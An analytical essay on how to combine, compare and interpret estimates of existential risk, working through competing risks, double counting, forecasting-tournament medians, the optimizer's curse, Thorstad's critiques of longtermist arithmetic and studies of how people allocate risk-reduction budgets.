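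Guesses made without evidence can distort the total more when the list of hazards is long. *Universal Doomsday* (2013) considers N independent threats and treats every possible survival rate for each as equally plausible. This gives humanity a 1/2 chance of surviving each threat and a 1/2^N chance of surviving them all, which is 50% for one threat and 3% for five. Splitting "pandemics" into "viruses" and "bacteria" would therefore halve the estimated chance of survival without any new evidence. When estimates have little evidence behind them, it helps to check whether grouping the same hazards differently would change the total.

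### Which catastrophe comes first

Because humanity can lose its potential only once, "the risk from AI" could mean either the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe if there were no other hazards, or the chance that AI causes one before anything else does. Statisticians call this the problem of competing risks. *On competing risk and degradation processes* describes it as several agents competing for one item's lifetime, like the parts of a machine that stops when any part fails.

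If the hazards are independent, their cumulative hazards add. A hazard with a stand-alone risk of rᵢ has a cumulative hazard of Hᵢ = −ln(1 − rᵢ), and the sum of these, H, gives a total risk of 1 − e^(−H). If each hazard contributes the same share of the danger throughout the period, the chance that hazard i strikes first is

(Hᵢ / H) × (1 − e^(−H))

In Ord's table, AI has a cumulative hazard Hᵢ of 0.105, and the total H for all hazards is 0.197. If Ord's 10% for AI is a stand-alone risk, the chance that an AI catastrophe occurs first is 9.6%. For engineered pandemics, a stand-alone risk of 3.3% gives a 3.1% chance of occurring first. The difference is much larger when the risks are high. Two hazards with stand-alone risks of 60% give a total risk of 84%, and each has a 42% chance of occurring first.

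Timing affects the split between causes but not the total. If all the AI risk came in the first twenty years and all the other risks came later, an AI catastrophe would come first in the full 10% of worlds, and the share in which an engineered pandemic came first would fall to 2.9%.

First-strike chances and stand-alone risks also require different arithmetic. Only one hazard can strike first, so first-strike chances don't overlap and their sum is the total. Ord's total should be 19% if his entries are first-strike chances, or 17.8% if they are stand-alone risks from independent hazards. With much higher estimates, adding stand-alone risks could produce a total above 100%.

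Adding cumulative hazards gives the wrong total if the causes depend on each other. The competing-risks paper describes a hypothetical machine in which each part fails when its accumulated hazard reaches a random threshold. If all the parts share one threshold, the machine stops when the largest accumulated hazard reaches it, and the smaller ones add nothing. The total risk then equals the largest single risk, which is the lower bound above.

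### Hazards that trigger each other

A compound risk arises from two or more distinct events. EA Forum's *Compound existential risk* gives the example of the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which two aircraft collided on a runway. The airport was congested with flights diverted by a terrorist attack at another airport, so the planes could not use separate taxi routes. In an existential example, climate change raises international tension, which sets off a race to build AI.

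Routes that involve two hazards are easy to count twice. Suppose AI carries a 10% risk, of which one percentage point exists only because climate change started an AI race, and climate change carries a separate 0.1% risk. A climate specialist might report 1.1% and an AI specialist 10%. Both could be right, but adding their figures gives 11.1%, which counts the shared percentage point twice. The correct total is 10.1%. AI and pandemics can overlap in the same way. Hadshar reports that participants in the 2022 tournament named biological and nuclear weapons among the means an AI system might use to kill everyone, so a pandemic designed by an AI system could easily be counted under both headings.

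The simplest rule is to count each route under the hazard that completes the catastrophe and note how much of that risk depends on an earlier trigger. The AI race would go under AI, and so would a pathogen released by an AI system trying to take power. Counting by trigger gives the same total if everyone does it consistently.

Some routes to extinction don't fit under a single hazard. A nuclear war might leave scattered survivors whom a pandemic then kills, even though civilization could have survived either one alone. If specialists on each hazard assume the rest of the world is intact, they would leave this route out, so it needs its own row. As an invented example, if the chance of such a war is 30%, the chance of a severe pandemic while the survivors are vulnerable is 5%, and the chance that the pandemic then ends humanity is 5%, the route adds 0.075 percentage points to the total. That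 is close to Ord's whole estimate for nuclear war.

*Beyond Simple Existential Risk* criticizes the field, including *The Precipice*, for treating hazards as almost independent. In *Learning to Manage the Multirisk World*, Wiener (2020) points out that the joint effect of several hazards may be larger or smaller than the sum of their separate effects. His examples include people exposed to both asbestos and tobacco smoke, and tsunamis that damage nuclear power stations.

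The sum is an upper bound only for the routes on the list, so the total can exceed it if the list omits compound routes. Nobody seems to know how large the omitted routes are. In Ord's table, they would have to add several percentage points to matter as much as the uncertainty about AI. For someone who thinks AI is a minor risk, they could be a large part of the total.

### Why the tournament's causes don't add up to its total

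Participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament estimated the risk from individual causes and, separately, the total risk. These are the superforecasters' median answers for 2100, from Hadshar's account. "Catastrophe" means that more than 10% of humanity dies within five years, and "extinction" includes any fall in the population to below 5,000.

| Cause | Catastrophe | Extinction |
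|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% |
| Other natural causes | 0.05% | 0.0043% |
| *Sum of causes* | *7.98%* | *0.47%* |
| *Total, asked directly* | *9.05%* | *1%* |

The pathogen figures come from a single-round survey after the tournament, because the funders worried that discussing those questions could spread dangerous information.

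The individual causes account for most of the total risk of catastrophe but less than half of the total risk of extinction. Their share of extinction risk is even smaller for 2050, when AI, nuclear weapons and other natural causes sum to 0.04% and the total is 0.3%. Read literally, the 2100 figures would mean that superforecasters see more extinction risk in causes the organizers didn't ask about (0.53%) than in AI (0.38%).

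A more likely explanation is that the medians for separate hazards don't generally sum to the median total. Suppose three forecasters each give a different hazard 1% and the other two 0.01%. Every forecaster's total is 1.02%, so the median total is too. But the median for each hazard is 0.01%, and the three medians sum to 0.03%. The sum can also be too high. If each forecaster gives 0% to a different hazard and 1% to the other two, the medians sum to 3% although everyone's total is 2%. Means don't have this problem, because the mean of the totals always equals the sum of the means.

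Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, published statistics that make it possible to test this explanation. He converted the participants' forecasts into annual rates and left out answers of exactly zero. His figures cover superforecasters and experts together:

| Annual extinction risk | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.0129% | 0.120% |
| Nuclear weapons | 0.00128% | 0.0208% |
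| Other natural causes | 0.00006% | 0.0084% |
| *Sum of causes* | *0.0142%* | *0.149%* |
| *Total, asked directly* | *0.0287%* | *0.165%* |

The medians sum to half the median total, but the means sum to 90% of the mean total, so most of the gap comes from using medians. The remaining tenth has to cover pathogens, which these figures omit, along with unknown hazards and any inconsistency in people's answers. Geometric means, which some forecasters prefer for combining probabilities, also fall short, summing to 48% of the total.

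Means are not necessarily better forecasts, though. The mean total is nearly six times the median, and the highest answer, 4.04% a year, accounts for about 16% of that mean. The safest method is to add up the causes for each forecaster and then take the median of those totals, which adds the causes correctly and keeps one extreme answer from dominating.

If the forecasters' estimates had fallen in the same order on every hazard, the medians would have added correctly, because the same person would have been in the middle every time. Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that predictions in the tournament were highly correlated across topics, so people who gave high estimates for AI tended to give high ones for nuclear weapons and pandemics too. The correlation evidently wasn't strong enough to make the medians add correctly.

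### The optimizer's curse

In a long list of uncertain estimates, the largest is more likely than the others to be too high, because overestimating a threat can move it to the top. This effect is called the *optimizer's curse*. In June 2026, the forum writer titotal argued in *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* that it could enormously inflate the estimate for the leading existential risk.

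The argument rests on a simulation in which an evaluator considers 100 threats. Their true probabilities start at 1 in 10 million and follow a power law, so threats at least ten times as probable are a tenth as common. Each estimate is the true probability multiplied by a random error, and about 68% of the time it is within a factor of 100 of the truth. The evaluator then picks the threat with the highest estimate. Over several thousand runs, this threat typically had an estimated probability of around 1 in 100 and a true probability of around 1 in a million. The median overestimate was a factor of 60,000.

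The result changes a great deal with the inputs:

| Version of the model | Median overestimate of the top threat |
|---|---|
| Standard settings | × 60,000 |
| 10 threats instead of 100 | about × 1,000 |
| 1,000 threats | about × 1 million |
| Typical error a factor of 10, not 100 | about × 600 |
| Smaller errors and a wider spread of true risks | over × 100 |
| Every threat underestimated 1,000-fold on average | about × 10 |

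Combining several favourable settings can remove the curse altogether, as titotal acknowledges.

Another version compares 50 well-understood threats, whose estimates are typically off by a factor of 10, with 50 speculative ones, whose estimates are typically off by a factor of 100. The top speculative threat looked 175 times as dangerous as the top well-understood one but was actually a quarter as dangerous. Ord's estimate for AI is 100 times his estimate for nuclear war. So titotal suggests that someone who had Ord's numbers but thought the AI estimate much less reliable could reasonably consider nuclear war the greater risk.

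The commenter dan.pandori replied that the choice of inputs fully explains the result, because the true risks span about two orders of magnitude and the errors about eight. titotal then ran a version with true risks spanning seven orders of magnitude and smaller errors, and the median overestimate was still more than a hundredfold. Another commenter, Jack_S, objected that the model practically rules out high-probability threats from the start and gives the evaluator no way to learn from evidence. He added that several people identified AI as a danger independently, often long before anyone ranked it against other threats.

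Jack_S is right about the starting assumption. Under the standard settings, the chance that any of the 100 threats has a true probability above 1% is about 1 in 1,000. Someone who starts with that belief should distrust any estimate of 10%, but few people who study AI would accept it. Jim Buhler made a related point about global health, where researchers know roughly how effective a typical programme is and can adjust a surprisingly high estimate downward. It is much less clear what a typical existential threat looks like.

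The size of the errors matters just as much, and titotal based it on how widely forecasters disagree. But much of that disagreement is between people who are pessimistic about everything and people who are optimistic about everything, as the tournament's correlations show. General pessimism raises all of one person's estimates together without changing their order, so it doesn't contribute to the curse. The post mentions that correlated errors would weaken the effect but leaves them out of the model. (General pessimism would still make the total too high.)

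A factor of 50,000 therefore seems far too large for any real estimate, but the direction of the bias is probably right for estimates with little evidence behind them. A total of such estimates is biased in the same direction, because one large overestimate can dominate a sum. Dividing Ord's AI estimate by 50,000 and leaving his other estimates unchanged would still give a total of 8.7%. Almost all of that comes from engineered pandemics and the "unforeseen" and "other" categories, whose estimates may be too high for the same reason.

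The curse doesn't necessarily change which threat people should work on. MaxReith pointed out in the comments that when all the estimates are equally unreliable, the threat with the highest estimate is still the best choice, even though that estimate is too high. The best choice can change when some estimates are much less reliable than others.

### Adding up causes or judging the whole

A forecaster can also estimate the total directly, without listing hazards. This includes unknown hazards and compound routes and avoids double counting, but it gives other people little to check. In the tournament, the median domain expert put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 6%, against the superforecasters' 1%. Estimates for individual causes help show where the groups disagree. AI experts put the risk from AI at 3%, biosecurity experts put the risk from engineered pathogens at 1%, and experts put the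 risk from nuclear weapons at 0.55%. Each figure is a median from a different set of people, so the differences are only a rough guide, but AI appears to account for about half of the five-point gap between the totals. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the published paper on the tournament, also reports that specialists were more pessimistic than superforecasters, especially about AI, and that four months of discussion did little to change either side's views.

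A list of separate hazards is easier to check, but adding hazards to it can push the total too high if the author is reluctant to give any of them a very low probability.

The two methods are most useful when the same person makes both estimates and checks them against each other. If she puts the risk from AI at 5% and the total at 3%, she has contradicted herself, because the total can't be lower than its largest part. If her causes sum to 5% and her total is 8%, she should be able to say whether the other three percentage points come from unknown hazards, compound routes or no specific source. If she can't, one of the estimates needs to change, and she can start by reviewing her list of causes.

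## Measuring how much a reduction in risk achieves

A claim that a programme "cuts existential risk by 10%" is ambiguous in two ways. The 10% could be an absolute reduction, measured in percentage points, or a relative one, measured as a fraction of the starting risk. The risk could also be for one period or for the whole future.

Suppose humanity faces a 20% risk of extinction in each of the next ten centuries, and a programme lowers this century's risk to 18% without affecting the risk in later centuries. Across 1,000 such worlds, the programme saves 20 this century on average. Each of those 20 has only a 13% chance of surviving the other nine centuries, so on average fewer than three survive all ten.

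| | Before | After | Absolute reduction | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk this century | 20% | 18% | 2 percentage points | 10% |
| Cumulative risk over ten centuries | 89.3% | 89.0% | 0.27 percentage points | 0.3% |

All four reductions describe the same programme, and a fundraiser would presumably quote the 10%. The proportional gain in survival is the same over either horizon. The chance of surviving one century rises from 80% to 82%, and the chance of surviving ten rises from 10.7% to 11.0%. Both are increases of a fortieth, because survival over ten centuries is a product of ten factors, and raising one factor by a fortieth raises the product by a fortieth.

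### Percentage points, basis points and microdooms

Most projects could change existential risk only slightly, so people who compare them use small units. A basis point, borrowed from finance, is a hundredth of a percentage point. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* defines a smaller unit, the microdoom, as a one-in-a-million probability of existential catastrophe.

| Unit | Probability | In microdooms |
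|---|---|---|
| Percentage point | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| Basis point | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| Microdoom | 1 in 1 million | 1 |

By Ord's estimates, eliminating the risk from asteroids and comets would avert about one microdoom over a century, and eliminating the risk from nuclear war would avert about 1,000.

The post estimates that one more person working on AI safety averts 49 microdooms. It assumes that 350 people work in the field now and that a workforce of 100,000 would cut the risk by 20 percentage points. A logarithmic curve with these inputs gives almost the same answer:

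0.2 × ln(351/350) / ln(100,000) ≈ 50 in a million

On that curve, an extra person would avert only about 5 microdooms if 3,500 people already worked in the field. The result also depends on the assumed 20-percentage-point reduction in risk, which is possible only if the risk from AI is at least 20%. If AI carried a 1% risk and the full workforce could eliminate it, one more person would avert about 2.5 microdooms today. The author calls the models "extremely naive and simple", which seems fair.

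A microdoom is an absolute reduction in risk, but the unit doesn't specify a period. If later centuries are dangerous, averting 49 microdooms this century achieves much less than averting 49 microdooms of cumulative risk over a billion years.

### Bostrom's millionth of a percentage point

The best-known claim about a tiny reduction comes from a 2013 paper by Bostrom. He imagined a billion people living on Earth at any time for another billion years, enough for 10^16 lives of a hundred years each. He concluded that reducing existential risk by "a mere one-millionth of one percentage point" would be worth at least 100 million lives. That reduction is 10^−8, or a hundredth of a microdoom, and multiplying it by 10^16 lives gives 10^8. Like the other calculations here, this one counts future lives equally and values an action by the expected number of lives it adds.

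Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that the claim is misleading. The multiplication works only if the action adds 10^−8 to the chance that humanity survives the whole billion years, which is an absolute reduction in cumulative risk.

An action can add 10^−8 to that chance only if the chance is at least 10^−8 afterwards. If the risk is constant, it must then be no higher than 1.84 in a million per century, about 100,000 times lower than the 20% that Thorstad takes as typical of pessimists. This seemingly negligible reduction in cumulative risk therefore requires an enormous fall in the risk per century.

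Thorstad also objects that people today have little control over cumulative risk, because most of it lies in centuries they can barely influence. If this century carries a one-in-ten risk, about 100,000 later generations would have to face no risk to bring the average down to one in a million. Ord praised this part of the paper. He suggests a constitution for humanity that would limit each generation to a diminishing share of a finite "existential risk budget".

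A commenter on Thorstad's forum post found it clearer to divide the future into two stages. Suppose humanity has a 1% chance of surviving the next thousand years and, if it does, a 0.01% chance of lasting a billion years. The overall chance is one in a million. Adding 10^−8 to it means raising the first chance from 1% to 1.01%, which people today might manage without having to make any later century safer.

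### What a cut is worth if risk never changes

*High risk, low reward* sets out a simple model, credited to Ord, for valuing a cut in this century's risk. Every century that humanity survives has the same value v, and every century carries the same extinction risk r. The expected value of the future is then

v × [(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v(1 − r)/r

At a constant risk of 20% per century, the expected value of the future is four centuries' worth, compared with 999 centuries' worth at 0.1%. In Bostrom's scenario, a constant 20% risk reduces the expected number of future lives from 10^16 to about 4 billion.

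Now suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks alone. The chance of getting through the century rises by f × r. A world that gets through it can expect 1/r centuries in all, counting this one, so the cut is worth

f × r × v/r = f × v

Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century, whether the risk falls from 20% to 18% or from 0.2% to 0.18%. A higher starting risk makes the cut larger in percentage points but also shortens the future we can expect if we survive the century, and these two effects cancel. Even eliminating this century's risk is worth only one extra century.

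An absolute cut of x is worth x × v/r, so the same cut is worth less when the starting risk r is higher. A cut of 0.1 percentage points is worth half a year if the risk starts at 20%, and fifty years if it starts at 0.2%.

These results depend heavily on the assumptions. The table gives the value of a 10% relative cut, measured in centuries as valuable as the present one:

| Assumptions | Present risk of 20% | Present risk of 0.2% |
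|---|---|---|
| Constant risk and value, cut this century only | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| The same, but the cut applies in every century | 0.56 | 56 |
| The *N*th century is worth *N* times the first | 0.5 | 50 |
| The *N*th century is worth *N*² times the first | 4.5 | 49,950 |
| Risk falls to 0.01% a century after two centuries | 160 | 2 |

In the middle three rows, a higher present risk makes the cut less valuable. Thorstad calls this a "dialectical flip", because people usually cite high risk as a reason to work on reducing it. Ord replied that he had made broadly the same point in *The Precipice*.

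The flip occurs because a high estimate for this century also raises the risk in every later one. In the last row, which represents the time of perils hypothesis, the later risk is fixed separately, and the higher present risk makes the cut 80 times more valuable. Under this hypothesis, the cut's value also depends heavily on how long the dangerous period lasts. If a 20% risk lasts for twenty centuries instead of two, the value falls from 160 centuries to 3. *High risk, low reward* compares this to the situation of someone with a 20% chance of dying each day. Extra protection is well worth buying if the danger lasts a weekend, but if it lasts a year, she will almost certainly die anyway.

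### Reducing one hazard when others remain

Thorstad's next objection concerns "background risk", his term for the risk that remains after people reduce one hazard. His example is Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie's 2017 calculation of the value of spending $250 billion on biosecurity.

They assumed that the money would cut the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1% in relative terms. A catastrophe would cost 10^16 years of life, the total for ten billion people living for another million years. If N is the expected number of such catastrophes per century, the cost of saving a year of life is

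$250 billion / (N × 10^16 × 0.01)

The three methods of estimating N gave costs from about 13 cents to $1,600 per year of life saved. Governments often pay tens of thousands of dollars for the same benefit, so the spending looked worthwhile.

Thorstad divides the total risk per century, r, into a biological part b and a part n from everything else. The spending lowers the total from b + n to 0.99b + n. If the cut applies in every century, the expected gain in years of life is

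10^12 × 0.01b / (r × (r − 0.01b))

where 10^12 is the number of years that ten billion people live in a century. If it applies only to this century, the gain is 10^12 × 0.01b/r. This is the rule for an absolute cut again, with 0.01b as the size of the cut.

| Estimate of N | Original cost per year of life | Cut in every century, r = 20% | Cut this century, r = 20% | Cut this century, r = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
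| 0.005 to 0.02 | $0.13–0.50 | $50–200 | $250–1,000 | $25–50 |
| 0.0000016 to 0.00008 | $31–1,600 | $12,500–625,000 | $62,500–3.1 million | $3,100–156,000 |
| 0.00005 to 0.00014 | $18–50 | $7,100–20,000 | $36,000–100,000 | $1,800–5,000 |

Two values in the first row differ from Thorstad's tables. He prints an original upper cost of $5.00, but the formula gives $0.50. He also prints $13 in the last column, but the value is $25 under his rule that biological risk can't exceed total risk.

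Thorstad compares these costs with those of the best global health charities, about $100 per year of life. If the total risk is 20% and only this century's risk is cut, biosecurity costs more than that under every estimate of N. If the total risk is 1%, biosecurity is cheaper only under the highest estimates of N.

Most of the change comes from humanity's expected lifespan. The original calculation assumes 10,000 centuries. A constant 20% risk per century reduces that to about five, which makes each year of life 2,000 times as expensive to save. A constant 1% risk reduces it to about 100, which multiplies the cost by 100. Ord said he didn't see how this objection was very different from the one about cumulative risk, and the arithmetic supports him, because both depend on whether high risk persists.

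Thorstad also points out in footnotes that Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated the size of the future independently of the chance of a catastrophe, although a more dangerous future should be shorter. Ord wished Thorstad had developed this point further.

### The replies to Thorstad

Ord agreed that surviving a billion years would require an average risk of about 1 in a billion a year. But he thought such low rates were possible, because the nautilus family has survived for around 500 million years. In his view, Bostrom's argument needs only a small chance, perhaps 1 in a million, that humanity's risk falls that far, and the action Bostrom is evaluating doesn't have to cause the reduction.

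The last point seems right, and it answers Thorstad's claim that Bostrom's small reduction is really a very large one. Whether a one-in-a-million chance is enough depends on which risk an action reduces. At a risk of 1 in a billion a year, the chance of surviving a billion years is 37%. A one-in-a-million chance of reaching that level of risk gives humanity roughly a 4 in 10 million chance of lasting the full period, which is well above 10^−8. But to raise the chance of lasting that long by 10^−8, an action would have to cut a 20% risk this century by about two percentage points. Cutting this century's risk by only 10^−8 would add fewer than 100 expected lives, not 100 million. If the chance of reaching that level were 10%, the same cut would add several million. Ord said his best guess for this chance was much higher than one in a million.

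Ord also defended Millett and Snyder-Beattie's figure of a million years for humanity's expected future, which is about how long a typical species lasts. Even a 1 in 400 chance of lasting as long as the nautilus would add 1.25 million years to that expectation. He thought the assumption that risk stays high was more contentious than the million-year figure. One reply asked why, and called that assumption the main point of disagreement. Ord did see a possible weakness in such estimates, because most of the expected value may come from a few unlikely, very long futures. Someone might accept the average and still doubt that it is a good basis for decisions.

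Thorstad gave his fullest answer to the commenter who proposed the two stages. He repeated that people who expect risk to fall need to argue for it, and added that assigning a probability to a safe future is not an argument. This demand is fair, but it also applies to people who are confident that risk will never fall, since that too is a prediction about the distant future. The value of a cut this century is low only for someone who is very confident in that prediction.

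A later post, *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, supposes a 10% chance that humanity could ever bring its risk close to zero, and a 10% chance that a world saved from one catastrophe would avoid all the others before then. Together, these reduce the value of preventing the catastrophe by a factor of 100. The post argues that this makes little difference when the future might hold 10^52 people. A commenter objected that the argument had changed and now depends on some technology, probably advanced AI, that can eliminate every other risk, so people who doubt that such a technology is possible have less reason to accept the conclusion.

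*Extinction risk and longtermism* argues that longtermists, who give great weight to the distant future, don't need to rely on tiny probabilities. It quotes the researcher Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to give a very high or very low probability to humanity surviving a billion years. It also cites the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, who thought Stern's extinction rate of 0.1% a year was at least ten times too high. If 0.1% and 0.01% are equally likely, humanity's expected future is the average of 1,000 and 10,000 years, or 5,500. A known rate would have to be 0.018% to give the same result, which is much closer to Ng's figure than to Stern's. Uncertainty about a constant rate again raises the expected future, but only about fivefold, far less than Bostrom's argument needs.

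### Choosing between several hazards

Remaining risk also matters within a single century. If the hazards are independent, cutting one risk by x raises the chance of survival by x multiplied by the chance of surviving all the others. Suppose humanity faces a 1% risk from a pandemic and then a 99% risk from AI. Eliminating the pandemic risk raises the chance of survival from 0.99% to 1%, a gain of one basis point. Without the risk from AI, eliminating the pandemic risk would raise the chance of survival by one percentage point.

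The effect is much smaller with Ord's estimates. If the hazards he lists are independent, eliminating the 10% risk from AI lowers the total by 9.1 percentage points, and eliminating the 3.3% risk from engineered pandemics lowers it by 2.8. Eliminating both lowers it by 12.3 points, slightly more than the sum of the two separate reductions, because removing either hazard increases the benefit of removing the other.

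A smaller percentage-point improvement in the chance of survival can achieve more than a larger one. *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) gives an example with two catastrophes that humanity has a 4% and a 40% chance of surviving. Raising the 4% to 9% makes the chance of surviving both 3.6% (9% × 40%), while raising the 40% to 80% makes it only 3.2% (4% × 80%). The 5-point improvement is better because it multiplies the chance of surviving both by 2.25, and the 40-point improvement multiplies it by 2.

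They derive a general rule for dividing a fixed budget among hazards. Let s be the current chance of surviving a hazard, and a the amount by which spending the whole budget on it would raise that chance. Money should go first to the hazard with the lowest s/a. Spending raises s, and so raises the ratio; once it matches the next lowest, the money should be shared so that the ratios stay equal.

Suppose humanity has a 10% chance of surviving hazard A and a 50% chance of surviving hazard B. Spending the whole budget on A would raise the first chance by 20 percentage points, and spending it all on B would raise the second by 40. Each dollar adds twice as many points when spent on B. But the rule gives A 87.5% of the money, because the ratio of the current chance of survival to the gain from the whole budget is 0.5 for A and 1.25 for B. The chance of surviving both is then 15.1%, compared with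 14% for an even split and 9% if B gets everything.

#### How people divide the money

Elga and colleagues tested whether people follow this rule by asking participants to act as the director of an organization that works to reduce existential risk. Participants divided a hypothetical $100 million among three independent disasters, with instructions to minimize the chance that any of them happened. For each disaster, they saw its probability and how much spending the full budget on it would reduce that probability. The researchers generated 120 problems at random, and each participant answered six. The analysis covers 2,072 people in the United States who passed an attention check, 783 of them in the first experiment.

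Participants spread the money too evenly. Their answers averaged 1.03 on a measure of evenness that reaches 1.10 for three equal shares, while the best answers averaged 0.83. They rightly gave more money to disasters that responded well to spending, but not enough to those that humanity was least likely to survive. A simple model fitted to their choices gave responsiveness a weight of 2.39 and the chance of survival a weight of 0.97. The same model fitted to the best answers gave weights of 2.98 and 3.63.

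A second experiment tried two other ways of presenting the problems. One group of 797 people saw the chance of avoiding each disaster instead of the chance of suffering it. Another group of 492 also saw the factor by which the full budget would multiply each chance of survival, which is nearly the answer. Neither presentation helped, and the fitted weight on survival was even lower, at 0.34 and 0.40. Of those who saw the multiplying factors, 59% failed the attention check, compared with about 34% in the other conditions.

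Elga and colleagues report that average allocations didn't differ between the presentations, but one of their tests could not have found a difference, because each person's three shares add up to the whole budget and so always average a third. The strong correlations between the groups' answers to the same problems (0.83 to 0.90) are better evidence, as is a further analysis that accounts for the fixed total.

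The researchers suggest showing decision-makers complete budgets, each labelled with its effect on total risk, instead of asking them to compare projects one at a time. They acknowledge that policymakers might do better than the public, and that real projects usually have diminishing returns, which would justify spreading the money more.

#### Whether the effect matters at realistic risks

The problems in the experiment involved extremely high risks. In one, the three disasters had probabilities of 98%, 91% and 57%, leaving less than a 0.1% chance of surviving all of them. When Elga posted the study on a forum, a commenter called Vasco objected that real risks are far lower. If every risk is at most 10%, the chance of surviving the others is close to 1, so choosing the project that removes the most percentage points of risk per dollar is nearly right.

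Elga agreed that the difference is then modest, and noted that Ord makes the same point in Appendix D of *The Precipice*. If the chances of surviving two risks are 90% and 99%, a small cut in the larger risk raises the overall chance of survival by 10% more than an equal cut in the smaller one. If the lower chance is 80%, the advantage is 24%. Nobody knows the cost of removing a basis point of risk from AI or pandemics to within 10% or 24%, so for someone with Ord's estimates this correction is too small to change many decisions. But for someone who puts the risk from AI at 50%, removing a percentage point from that risk does about twice as much good as removing one from a small risk.

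### When people survive the catastrophes

Remaining risk has the opposite effect when catastrophes make people poorer without killing everyone. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) measures the benefit of preventing a catastrophe by the largest share of consumption society would permanently give up to prevent it.

In their simplest example, society would give up 33% of consumption to prevent a catastrophe that is certain to halve consumption at a future date. If a second, identical catastrophe is also coming, society would give up 40% to prevent the first, because the second will leave people poorer, and poorer people lose more welfare from each further loss. This result holds only if people are sufficiently averse to risk. In Thorstad's calculation, by contrast, a second catastrophe leaves nobody to benefit from preventing the first.

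Preventing two catastrophes is also worth less than the sum of preventing each alone. Society would give up 60% of consumption to prevent both, although the separate amounts add up to 80%. If preventing each one costs 35%, either project passes a cost-benefit test by itself, but the best policy is to prevent only one. Paying for the first makes people poorer, so the second 35% hurts them more.

Choosing the best project first and then the next best can also lead to the wrong choice. Martin and Pindyck describe three catastrophes, one that society would give up 50% of consumption to prevent and two that it would give up 37.5% each to prevent. Preventing the first costs 33% of consumption, and preventing each of the others costs 20%. Society should prevent the first if it can prevent only one, but if it can prevent any number, it should prevent the other two and accept the first.

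They apply the method to seven hazards, including pandemics, climate change and nuclear terrorism, using what they call rough numbers. If society is moderately averse to risk, it should prevent five of them but not climate catastrophe or earthquakes. If it is more averse, it should prevent climate catastrophe but not bioterrorism, storms or earthquakes. A climate catastrophe is the least likely of the seven in any year, at 0.4%, but would do the most damage if it happened, so its ranking depends on how much weight society gives to the worst outcomes.

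The method also covers partial reductions. Halving a catastrophe's annual rate is worth more than half as much as eliminating the catastrophe. For example, if a moderately risk-averse society would give up 60% of consumption to eliminate a catastrophe, it would give up about 43% to halve its rate.

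## Comparing published estimates on a common basis

How much a cut in risk achieves depends on the size of the initial risk, and published estimates of total existential risk range from 0.2% to 50%. They differ partly because they cover different periods and events, and the remaining spread reflects real disagreement about the risk.

### What each estimate covers

Most of the older entries in the table below come from Aird's database, last updated in May 2020. They include figures from Leslie, Bostrom and Simpson, the 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks, 80,000 Hours and forecasters on Metaculus. The others are from the astronomer Martin Rees in *Our Final Century*, Willard Wells in *Apocalypse When?*, and the philosopher Will MacAskill.

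The two newest estimates are from 2026. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* reports answers that 59 people gave in February before attending a summit on existential risk. In a comment on the survey, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris gave his probability that AI will take over within ten years.

| Source | Event | Start | End | Figure | Conditions | Source type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
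| Leslie | Extinction | 1996 | 500 years later | 30% or more | None stated | One person's judgement |
| Bostrom | Existential disaster | 2002 | None given | 25% or more | None stated | One person's judgement |
| Rees | Present civilization does not survive | 2003 | End of century | 50% or more | None stated | One person's judgement |
| Oxford conference | Extinction | 2008 | 2100 | 19% | None stated | Median of attendees |
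| Wells | Extinction | 2009 | One year | 0.3–0.4% | None stated | Doomsday Argument |
| Simpson | "Global catastrophic risk" | 2016 | One year | 0.2% | None stated | Doomsday Argument |
| 80,000 Hours | Extinction | 2017 | "Next century" | 3% or more | None stated | Organization's judgement |
| Metaculus | No living humans | 2019 | 1 January 2100 | 1% | None stated | Median of forecasters |
| MacAskill | Existential catastrophe | 2019–20 | End of century | 1% | None stated | One person's judgement |
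| Ord | Existential catastrophe | 2020 | 100 years later | 1 in 6 | Allows for a serious response | One person's judgement |
| Tournament superforecasters | Extinction, or under 5,000 survivors | 2022 | 2100 | 1% | None stated | Median |
| Tournament experts | The same | 2022 | 2100 | 6% | None stated | Median |
| Summit survey | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 2026 | Before 2100 | 25% | None stated | Median of 59 attendees |
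| Shlegeris | AI takeover | 2026 | Ten years later | 35% | None stated | One person's judgement |

Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, generally assume that estimates that don't state their conditions describe "business as usual", in which people go on reducing risk about as much as they do now. Ord's 1 in 6 doesn't fit that assumption, because it allows for a stronger response in future.

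### Converting them to a hundred years

The Oxford conference's estimate of a 19% risk by 2100 implies an 81% chance of survival, which corresponds to a cumulative hazard of −ln(0.81), or 0.211. Dividing this by the 92 years from 2008 to 2100 gives an annual hazard of 0.229%. Over a hundred years the hazard is 0.229, so the risk per century is 1 − e^(−0.229), or 20.5%.

| Source | Chance of avoiding the event | Cumulative hazard | Years | Rate per year | Risk over 100 years |
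|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leslie | 70% | 0.357 | 500 | 0.071% | 6.9% |
| Rees | 50% | 0.693 | 97 | 0.71% | 51% |
| Oxford conference | 81% | 0.211 | 92 | 0.23% | 20.5% |
| Wells | – | – | 1 | 0.3–0.4% | 26–33% |
| Simpson | – | – | 1 | 0.2% | 18% |
| 80,000 Hours | 97% | 0.030 | 100 | 0.030% | 3% |
| Metaculus | 99% | 0.010 | 80 | 0.013% | 1.2% |
| MacAskill | 99% | 0.010 | 80 | 0.013% | 1.2% |
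| Ord | 83% | 0.182 | 100 | 0.18% | 16.7% |
| Tournament superforecasters | 99% | 0.010 | 78 | 0.013% | 1.3% |
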